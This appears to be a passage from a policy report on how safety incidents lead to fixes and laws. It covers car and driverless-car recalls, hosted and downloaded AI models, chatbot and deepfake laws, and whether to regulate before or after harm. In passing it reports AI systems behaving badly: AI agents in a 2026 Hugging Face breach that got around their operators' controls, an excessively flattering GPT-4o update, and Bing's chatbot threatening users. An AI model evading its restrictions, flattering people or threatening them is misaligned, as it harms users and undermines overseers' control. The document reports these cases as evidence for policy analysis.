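Political opposition also limited what the agency could require. Many cars of the 1974 model year would not start until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated this, and Congress barred the agency from requiring it. Airbags were not required in all new cars until the 1998 model year, almost thirty years after officials first proposed them.

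Mashaw and Harfst thought this was a bad trade, because defective parts cause only a small share of crashes, while a belt or an airbag protects people whatever caused the crash. The agency kept correcting individual products (the fifth step of the learning loop) but made fewer general rules (the sixth). An AI regulator could easily drift the same way, because it is much easier to prove that a chatbot gave dangerous answers last month, and to demand a patch, than to prove that a rule about how companies train their models will prevent harm in five years.

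### Takata: a recall that took more than fifteen years

Recalls can also be slow and incomplete. The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, a propellant that deteriorates after years of heat and humidity. In a crash, a deteriorated inflator could burst and throw metal fragments at the driver. One burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004. Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in November 2008, and six months later a teenager in Oklahoma died in a Honda that the recall did not cover.

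The early recalls were small because Takata blamed mistakes at particular factories in particular months. When inflators from other batches burst, carmakers extended the recall, then extended it again. The underlying fault was in the design, which used a moisture-sensitive propellant without a drying agent. Takata had also given carmakers false test data, and it pleaded guilty to fraud for this in 2017. The US recalls eventually covered about 67 million inflators.

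Many cars remained unrepaired after the cause was established. Manufacturers could not produce replacements fast enough, and some owners received new inflators with the same weakness, which later had to be replaced too. Many of the cars were old and had changed hands several times, so recall letters went to the wrong people. More than fifteen years after the first recall, millions of cars still had the dangerous inflators, which have killed at least 28 people in the United States.

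### Crash reports for driverless cars

Operators of driverless cars have a duty to report accidents that most AI companies lack. NHTSA's 2021 *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, or "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while a person stays attentive. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash was serious enough. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists a death, a trip to hospital and an inflated airbag among the triggers. The company doesn't have to decide first whether the software was to blame, which avoids a difficulty in California's AI law, where reporting can depend on whether a model was deceptive.

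The version now in force, NHTSA's third amendment, took effect on 16 June 2025. It gives companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and no longer requires them to report some minor crashes of Level 2 cars.

A report is useful only if it is complete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

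California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November, about five weeks after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct their software. It estimated that without the change, a similar accident might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine over the incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

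### Waymo's quick fixes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet of driverless cars. In September 2025 it finished installing software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update had an unexpected result: a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could be classified as blocking the bus, and drive on to make way. The feature that kept cars from blocking buses was older than the update and had not caused this problem before.

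Waymo identified the first case through its own monitoring on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had new software by 17 November, 56 days after the first case. The update required no dealer visits and was complete before Waymo filed the recall in December. Takata's recalls had taken years to reach the same stage of repair.

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the company said it had updated the software. Officials in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the fix. In one Austin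 case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citation over a school bus since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put better information about closures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was going on. Waymo stopped freeway driving, rewrote the software and had the new version on every car by 29 June.

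*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the state's objection to "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo has also withdrawn from freeways elsewhere, and its new recall of 4,488 vehicles does not yet have a final remedy.

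After the June recall, Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that this was the third time Waymo had kept driving after a fix that failed. The other case involved flooded roads. He also noted that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, though he acknowledged that the stories may not have caused them. His criticism has since become stronger because the freeway problem has persisted after both the stopgap and the full software remedy.

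The two recall reports describe similar errors. In front of a bus, the software gave too much weight to staying out of the way, and on the freeway it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo adjusted the balance each time. Perhaps engineers cannot fully predict how the software weighs such aims against one another, so correcting one conflict leaves others. The public record has too little detail to confirm this, but it would explain why Waymo has needed several attempts despite having excellent data and complete control of its fleet.

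Keeping the cars off freeways will work even if nobody understands the cause. Anthropic made a similar correction when it turned off internet access in its internal tests. Disabling a function also takes away whatever was useful about it, so the company has a constant reason to restore it early.

The incidents on freeways and beside school buses in the recall reports were all near misses, and the federal order applies only to crashes. Outsiders still learned of many because they happened on public roads, in front of police officers, construction workers and school buses, whereas usually only the user sees a chatbot's mistakes.

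### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's overall record was very good during the period in which these faults kept returning. Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about nine, would be some 85% below the human figure. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because the fleet has only just driven the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated it would need to cover without a death.

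These are the company's own figures, though insurance claims support them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent cars with modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re conducted the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either.

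*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead uses the reports that all companies file under the federal order. These reports lack mileage, so the paper can compare only the mix of crash types, not how often cars crash. Its findings are still consistent with an earlier study of 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most.

Unlike most AI systems, driverless cars have a published measure of use, which is miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database by the miles these cars drove in California. The monthly count of incidents rose very slightly while the rate per mile fell, but both trends were small enough to be due to chance. Even for driverless cars, the incident and mileage data matched poorly, because the incidents came from many places, not only California.

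A fleet of self-driving cars can be far safer than human drivers on average and still have a fault that will eventually kill a construction worker. Its cars also share their faults. Seven Waymos entered closed freeway lanes in one area on the same day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do.

### What a delay costs

How much harm a fault does before somebody fixes it depends on how fast people are adopting the product. Suppose that a fault causes r incidents a month at first, and that use grows continuously at a rate g. After t months the fault causes r·e^(gt) incidents a month. Adding these up until a fix arrives in month T gives

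harm before the fix = r(e^(gT) − 1)/g

If there are 10 incidents a month at the start and use doubles every six months, g is (ln 2)/6, or about 0.116. About 87 incidents occur before a fix made at 6 months, about 260 before one at 12 months, and about 1,300 before one at 24 months. Waiting four times as long therefore leads to 15 times as many incidents, and more than half of the 1,300 occur in the last six months. If use had stayed constant, there would have been 60 incidents in 6 months and 240 in 24 months.

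Delay also gives a rare catastrophe more chances to happen. If one incident in 1,000 is catastrophic, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 8% after 87 incidents and 73% after 1,300.

Growth in use can also cancel out a partial fix. If a patch prevents three quarters of incidents but use doubles every six months, monthly incidents will return to their old level within a year. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, about four and a half times its present fleet. To keep the number of incidents from rising, it would have to cut incidents per car by about 78%. General-purpose AI can spread faster than a fleet of cars. Meta's Muse agents, released in September 2026, soon had over four million users (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

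### Changing a model that runs on its developer's servers

Developers can correct hosted models very quickly. OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. By the company's account, some testers had felt before the release that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other measurements looked good and it had no specific test for flattery. The withdrawal did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's praise, for instance by giving up a medicine.

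Updating every copy at once can also spread mistakes. The flattering update reached hundreds of millions of people the same way its withdrawal did, and a routine update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault. Releasing a change to a small share of users first would limit the damage, but everyone else would have the old fault for longer.

A company may also find it hard to withdraw a model that people like. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Businesses that build products on a hosted model often prefer a fixed version, because an unannounced change could break their software.

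Going back to an earlier version removes what the latest update added but leaves older problems in place. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues reported in 2023 that assistants from several companies tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They traced this partly to training on people's ratings, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones. The withdrawal in April 2025 did not address that cause. OpenAI's correction before the Hugging Face breach had the same weakness.

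Developers can check for this by testing a patched model on cases that they did not use to make the patch. If they trained a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, they can make the same request in another language or spread it over ten innocent-looking questions. A model that fails these tests has probably learned only to refuse particular wordings. Passing them is better evidence that the patch works, but the Waymo cases show that tests can miss situations that occur in real use, such as unusual arrangements of traffic cones.

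### Downloaded models

A developer cannot correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, can run it on their own computers. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it, and users with some technical skill can train the safeguards out of their copies.

In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face. Researchers had found several months earlier that the dataset used to train the model included images of child sexual abuse. Other people uploaded their own copies. The recall of Takata airbags was slow, but carmakers could write to the registered owners, and old cars are eventually scrapped. No register records who has copies of a model's weights, and the weights do not wear out,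 although people may lose interest in them when better models appear.

The developer may not even learn that something has gone wrong because, as Matias and Zhang point out, it cannot observe incidents on other people's machines. They want reporting duties to extend to everyone involved in bringing a model into use. They were more worried by a University of Toronto experiment than by the breach of Hugging Face. In June 2026, researchers there showed that publicly available models could drive a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. No company could have stopped such a worm by shutting down its own servers.

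Open weights make it easier to find out why a model failed, because any researcher can rerun the exact version involved in an incident thousands of times, now or in ten years, without the developer's permission. The investigators at OpenAI could not do this with the prototype behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach. But publishing the weights also makes it much harder to correct or withdraw copies already in use.

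### Sorting harms by what can still be done

AI harms differ in how much is left to correct once people understand them.

| Type of harm | What a correction can achieve | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repairable | End the harm and undo most of the damage | An agent deletes files that have a backup; an automated system wrongly refuses a benefit that officials soon pay |
| Stoppable but not repairable | Prevent further cases | A software fault in a driverless fleet kills someone; a hosted chatbot gives fatal medical advice |
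| Neither stoppable nor repairable | At best, limit the spread | A worm runs on downloaded models; an attacker releases a pathogen; people permanently lose control of an AI system |

Some cases do not fit a single row. A bank can refund the victim of a scam that used a cloned voice, but nobody can withdraw the downloaded model that produced the voice, so the bank will have to keep refunding victims.

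For the harms in the middle row, learning from incidents works roughly as it did for cars. The first victims don't benefit, and the number of later victims depends on how quickly the company acts and whether its fix keeps working. With a computer worm or a pathogen, investigators might learn exactly what happened and still be unable to stop it from spreading.

A harm can become harder to repair over time, which moves it down the table. If the Dutch tax authority had repaid the parents it wrongly accused within a month, most of the damage could have been repaired. After years of debt, money could no longer make up for everything they had lost. Precautions can make a harm easier to repair. The company whose agent deleted its main database would have had only a brief disruption if it had kept a recent copy where the agent could not reach it. The decision to publish a model's weights has the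 largest effect, because the developer cannot reverse it and can no longer switch the model off. A developer that has kept the weights private can still publish them later.

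## How an incident becomes a law

A company can correct its own product, but a rule that binds every company needs legislators or officials to act. Whether they act depends partly on things that have little to do with the evidence, such as whether someone has already drafted a bill.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that draws the government's attention to a problem. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, Kingdon thought that three things usually develop separately: the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. When they come together, they open a "policy window", a short period in which supporters of a solution have a good chance of getting it adopted.

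Birkland's *After Disaster* narrowed the term "focusing event" to one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group of people. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. An air crash fits this definition well, but growing dependence on chatbots does not, however many people it affects. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 fell outside the definition, because it developed over months and experts had expected a pandemic.

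Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which will matter. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, because each side of the debate promotes its own account of the problem. A single event is often not enough, and opportunities to change the law tend to arise after several similar ones.

### The elixir poisonings and the 1938 drug law

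In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, an effective drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance before sending out 633 shipments. The law did not require it to check whether the mixture was toxic. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

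Reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association on 11 October and the FDA three days later. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field staff searched for the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. The FDA would have had no legal grounds to seize it if Massengill had called it a "solution".

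President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths from the elixir. Congress had been considering a new drug law since June 1933, more than four years before those reports. Cavers, who had helped draft the first bill and so was not a neutral observer, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and 1937. The bill failed in 1936 because the two houses disagreed about which agency should police advertising. Congress settled that dispute, which was unconnected with the elixir, in a separate act in March 1938.

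The deaths had a clearer effect on what the law contained. Cavers thought the deaths could well have happened under any of the earlier bills, which would have made it easier to seize a dangerous drug but would not have stopped a firm from selling an untested one. He also doubted that Congress would have accepted a general licensing system. After the poisonings, Congress added a requirement that firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This addressed the cause of the deaths and covered every new drug, not only those containing diethylene glycol. Frances Kelsey later used the requirement to hold back thalidomide.

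In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) used the 1938 law to examine what they call a "commonplace assertion", that new regulation follows crises. According to *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), Carpenter and Sin objected that scholars had hardly tested the claim, and that seeing a law follow a tragedy does not explain how the tragedy led to the law.

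In 1937 officials did much to turn deaths from a medicinal elixir into a case for regulation. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, recounts that the press first played down the deaths as those of Black southerners treating venereal disease. This changed when the Secretary of Agriculture distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for a sore throat. FDA officials used the occasion to argue for government licensing of new drugs.

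A larger poisoning seven years earlier had not led to a new drug law. During Prohibition, some of the poorest Americans drank a ginger extract for its alcohol, and in 1930 an adulterant in it paralysed tens of thousands of them. Wilcox (2008), in *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, reports that two partners in a Boston firm received fines and probation, and one later began a two-year prison term. Many people, including some of the victims, thought the drinkers had brought it on themselves. But in 1930 no administration had yet backed a new drug law, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the different outcome in 1937 was due to sympathy for the victims and how much to the bill already in Congress.

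### Different responses to similar crises

Balleisen and colleagues' essay concludes *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The editors mostly chose crises that were followed by some regulatory change, so the book cannot show how often crises lead to rules. They mention Hurricane Katrina as a crisis that may not have led to any. Major reforms can also happen without a crisis, as the US Acid Rain Program did in 1990.

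A single accident can produce very different rules. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, Germany shut eight reactors within months and passed a law to close the rest. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator. The United States kept its reactors running and ordered plants to add backup equipment. The three governments differed in how far they trusted their own regulators and in what voters already thought of nuclear power.

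The visibility of the damage also matters. Birkland found that the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which did highly visible damage to the Alaskan coast in 1989, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, whose effects were harder to see, had less concrete results in a debate that was already polarised.

A law that passes quickly may still take years to put into effect. Congress responded to the 2008 financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but agencies then spent years writing the detailed rules. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) estimates that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because both the causes and the remedies are complicated.

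### Which harms become rules

Politics filters the evidence from incidents in at least four ways.

1. Visible victims count for more than statistical ones. About 100 deaths from the elixir changed American drug law within months, while cars were killing around 50,000 Americans a year by 1966, according to Lupo, before Congress set up a national system of safety standards. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, lists an identifiable villain as another influence on the response.
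2. Prepared proposals win. Legislators in a hurry use what is ready, including parts unrelated to the incident. The 1938 law also regulated cosmetics.
3. Rules fit the last accident. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress required double hulls on oil tankers. The next great American spill, in 2010, came from a drilling rig.
4. Attention fades. Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public concern jumps after an alarming event and declines as people realise what a solution would cost. A careful investigation may therefore finish after the window has closed.

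### Deaths linked to companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued in October, and in January 2025 a California senator introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. While the legislature was considering it, a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025.

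Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) calls the law the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. It took effect on 1 January 2026. A New York law requiring companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services had been in force since November (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

No equivalent of the NTSB had investigated either death, so the legislators relied largely on lawsuits and published conversations. SB 243 requires companies to make clear that a chatbot is not human where users might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. These requirements only partly address what seems to have gone wrong. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters wrote was made up. OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, but it has acknowledged that its safeguards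 can weaken in long conversations, a problem that a notice or a hotline number would not correct.

Later laws match the incident more closely. Washington's March 2026 law prohibits chatbots from encouraging minors to keep information from trusted adults (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his mother. Oregon prohibits chatbots from simulating distress when a minor wants to end a conversation. California's September 2026 package includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). These limits could help if safeguards do weaken over time.

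California will also require chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. New York went further in October, banning a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for minors, effective 1 January 2027.

The deaths were probably a major cause of these laws, partly because the families made them hard to ignore. The Associated Press's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam Raine's mother holding his photograph at an event for the September laws. Protecting children from chatbots also has support in both parties. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that the Trump administration asked Congress not to override state laws that do this, although the president has warned states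 not to regulate AI in general. Adults who become dependent on chatbots have no comparable campaign, and many of the new protections stop at 18.

### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023 a boy at a school in Aledo, Texas, used an app to turn photographs of girls into nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Some of the images stayed up for about nine months. Senator Ted Cruz, whose office helped get them removed, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

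Some legislative work had begun before the girls' case. Virginia had prohibited the malicious sharing of sexual deepfakes in 2019, and campaigners had spent years pressing for laws on real images. The girls' case gave the federal bill recognisable victims and a specific complaint about slow removal. The cause needed little investigation, because a boy had easy access to a tool and a platform was slow to remove what he made with it. The act deals with publication and removal but does not prohibit selling the tool.

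The European Commission proposed Europe's first rule on sexual deepfakes in March 2022, without a famous case to prompt it, as part of a directive on violence against women. The EU adopted the directive in May 2024, and member states have until June 2027 to make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime if it is likely to cause serious harm. When girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found in September 2023 that boys had circulated fake nudes of them, the directive was still being negotiated, but the proposal already covered such images.

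A second European rule did follow an incident. Around New Year 2026, users of the platform X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. EU lawmakers were already negotiating amendments to the AI Act, mainly to simplify and postpone parts of it. They added a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent, and reached agreement in May 2026, with the ban to apply from 2 December. The ban covers the tool used to make the images, which the American act does not. Lawmakers acted quickly largely because a suitable bill was already under negotiation when the scandal broke.

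### The response to the Hugging Face breach

The main laws on frontier developers were enacted before the breach. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Supporters of these laws pointed mostly to forecasts and tests, so legislators can act without a disaster, but the laws they passed did not clearly cover the breach.

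Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in early September and asked OpenAI for internal communications and technical records by 1 October. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley objected to how little the outside investigators could see of the circumstances behind the attack. The inquiry could therefore fill the main gap in the public evidence, which concerns OpenAI's own decisions. The breach was not Hawley's only concern, since he also cited recent warnings from AI researchers, including one who had just resigned from Anthropic.

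On 29 September, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The administration's AI task force expects minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

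The task force began work in October. After Anthropic disclosed its models' visa applications, the task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at its first formal meeting, the task force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process, and that the next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for incidents during training and testing.

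Those practices address several weaknesses that the breach exposed. They cover an agent that gets around its operator's controls even if nobody outside the company is affected, and they provide channels for reporting near misses. They also ask companies to find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system, which OpenAI had done only in part before the breach. But the practices are voluntary. Although the task force uses the word "must", no statute requires companies to follow them. The federal audits of companies building the most capable models depend on a promise, whereas California will legally require independent audits of chatbots' risks to children.

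It is hard to say how much of this the breach caused. The agencies published their practices within about a week of the visa disclosure, so they must have started writing them earlier. The accord followed the breach, Anthropic's first disclosures and a month of public warnings from researchers, and any of these could have contributed. The measures fit only one of the two explanations for the breach. Auditors and internal controls could catch careless management, if the companies let the auditors examine it, but these measures would do less about models that look for ways around their restrictions.

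### A death that produced no safety rule

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. The NTSB found that the backup driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly, and that the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing self-driving cars on public roads.

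NHTSA did not impose that requirement. Its 2021 order made companies report crashes, which helps regulators only after a crash has happened, and in January 2025 it was still proposing a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of driverless cars. The case had an identified victim, a famous company and a thorough public investigation, but the NTSB took 20 months to finish. By then, Uber had changed its procedures and the crash was no longer front-page news. The bill that was furthest along in 2018 would have required safety reports but also allowed many more driverless cars onto the roads. The death strengthened opposition to the bill, which never reached a vote in the Senate.

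### Has AI regulation been faster or slower?

The two main American responses to AI harms took about as long to go from a prominent incident to a signed law as the response to the Exxon Valdez oil spill did.

| Incident | Binding rule | Time between them |
|---|---|---:|
| Elixir poisonings, October 1937 | US drug law, June 1938 | 8 months |
| Exxon Valdez spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months |
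| Seveso chemical accident, July 1976 | European directive, June 1982 | 6 years |
| Deepfakes at a Texas school, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 months |
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | 19 months |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | No new US federal law by early December 2026 | Nearly 5 months so far |

The comparison is rough because it mostly covers incidents that led to a law, and because the delay could be measured from a different event. For example, few people knew of Setzer's death until his mother sued, a year before SB 243.

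AI regulation has followed the arrival of the technology much faster than car regulation did. Americans had been driving for about seventy years before the 1966 car safety act, while Character.AI had been open to the public for about three years when California passed SB 243. Regulators of the most capable models acted without waiting for a serious incident.

But AI changes faster than cars or oil tankers did. The Take It Down Act gave platforms a year to set up their removal systems. Before that year was over, Grok was producing sexualised images on the same platform where its users published them.

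## Whether to regulate before the harm or after it

If governments wait for AI incidents before they make rules, some people will be harmed while the evidence builds up. If they act first, they may choose the wrong rules and lose benefits that nobody can measure afterwards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which summarises the science and deliberately recommends no policy. It notes that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Its evidence ends in December 2025, so it doesn't cover the most informative incident of 2026, the breach of Hugging Face, which happened within five months of publication.

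Which is worse, regulating too early or too late, depends largely on whether people can undo the harm and whether they can learn about it without first using the technology.

### The case for learning by trial

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try something until they have shown it to be harmless. He argued that small trials reveal unexpected dangers and give societies skills and wealth that help them deal with other dangers too. He thought anticipation, or predicting and preventing harm, suits dangers that people understand well, but he preferred resilience, or coping with harm and recovering from it, for the rest.

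Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, applies this reasoning to AI. If developers need permission for each new product, they make fewer mistakes but also learn less from them, and nobody can count the people who would have benefited from products that were never built. Early rules can also miss the harms that eventually occur, and they tend to remain unchanged once written. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. He would rely mainly on decentralised governance and "soft law" (non-binding standards and good practices), alongside existing remedies such as lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law.

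The obvious objection to trial and error is that some errors leave nobody able to try again. Wildavsky's answer was to keep trials small and varied, so that errors stay small. That is difficult when a company gives hundreds of millions of people the same model on the same day. Thierer makes an exception for some grave harms, including irreversible and catastrophic ones, and puts autonomous weapons in that category. But he expects critics to prove that a danger belongs there, and if the catastrophe has never happened, they may have no proof until it is too late.

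The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the argument furthest in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done well in minor ones, so small, visible failures would expose dangerous systems. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

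Critics reply that a system might behave well in minor jobs only because it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and better AI also makes deception easier to detect. The Hugging Face breach partly supports each side. The agents misbehaved in a test, before anyone had trusted them with important decisions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But when OpenAI discovered the earlier misbehaviour, it restarted the tests within days, without the redesign their argument depends on.

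Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. Such defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI. They oppose "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because it fails all at once if somebody steals a model or training becomes cheap. Nonproliferation also leaves more people relying on the same few models, and so exposed to the same flaws.

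Resilience has to be built before the harm, however, and governments have been slow to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), and describe schools, hospitals and power grids as at real risk. They still think restrictions would achieve little, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. But they accept that a few months could be valuable if defenders used them to repair their systems, and they see some merit in testing models before release to give defenders that time.

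They also object to restrictions on grounds of liberty, because a limit on what companies may release burdens people who have done nothing wrong, based on predictions that reasonable people reject. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example shows that precaution can be a mistake and that a government can reverse it.

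### The case for acting first

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People usually respond to a danger by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience. Bostrom argued that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no later chance to apply the lesson. He added that our institutions developed through experience with disasters that people survived, so we should not expect them to handle existential risks well.

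Narayanan and Kapoor answer that predicting harms without feedback is little better than guessing. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no reliable model of how an AI catastrophe would happen, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They compare it to the risk of an asteroid strike. In early 2025, astronomers gave one asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty.

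The comparison also supports the other side, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path before it arrived. If AI research can do something similar, governments have a reason to demand that research now. Otherwise, they may not know whether the risk is zero until the harm occurs, and it could be large in the meantime.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many depend on industry funding. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

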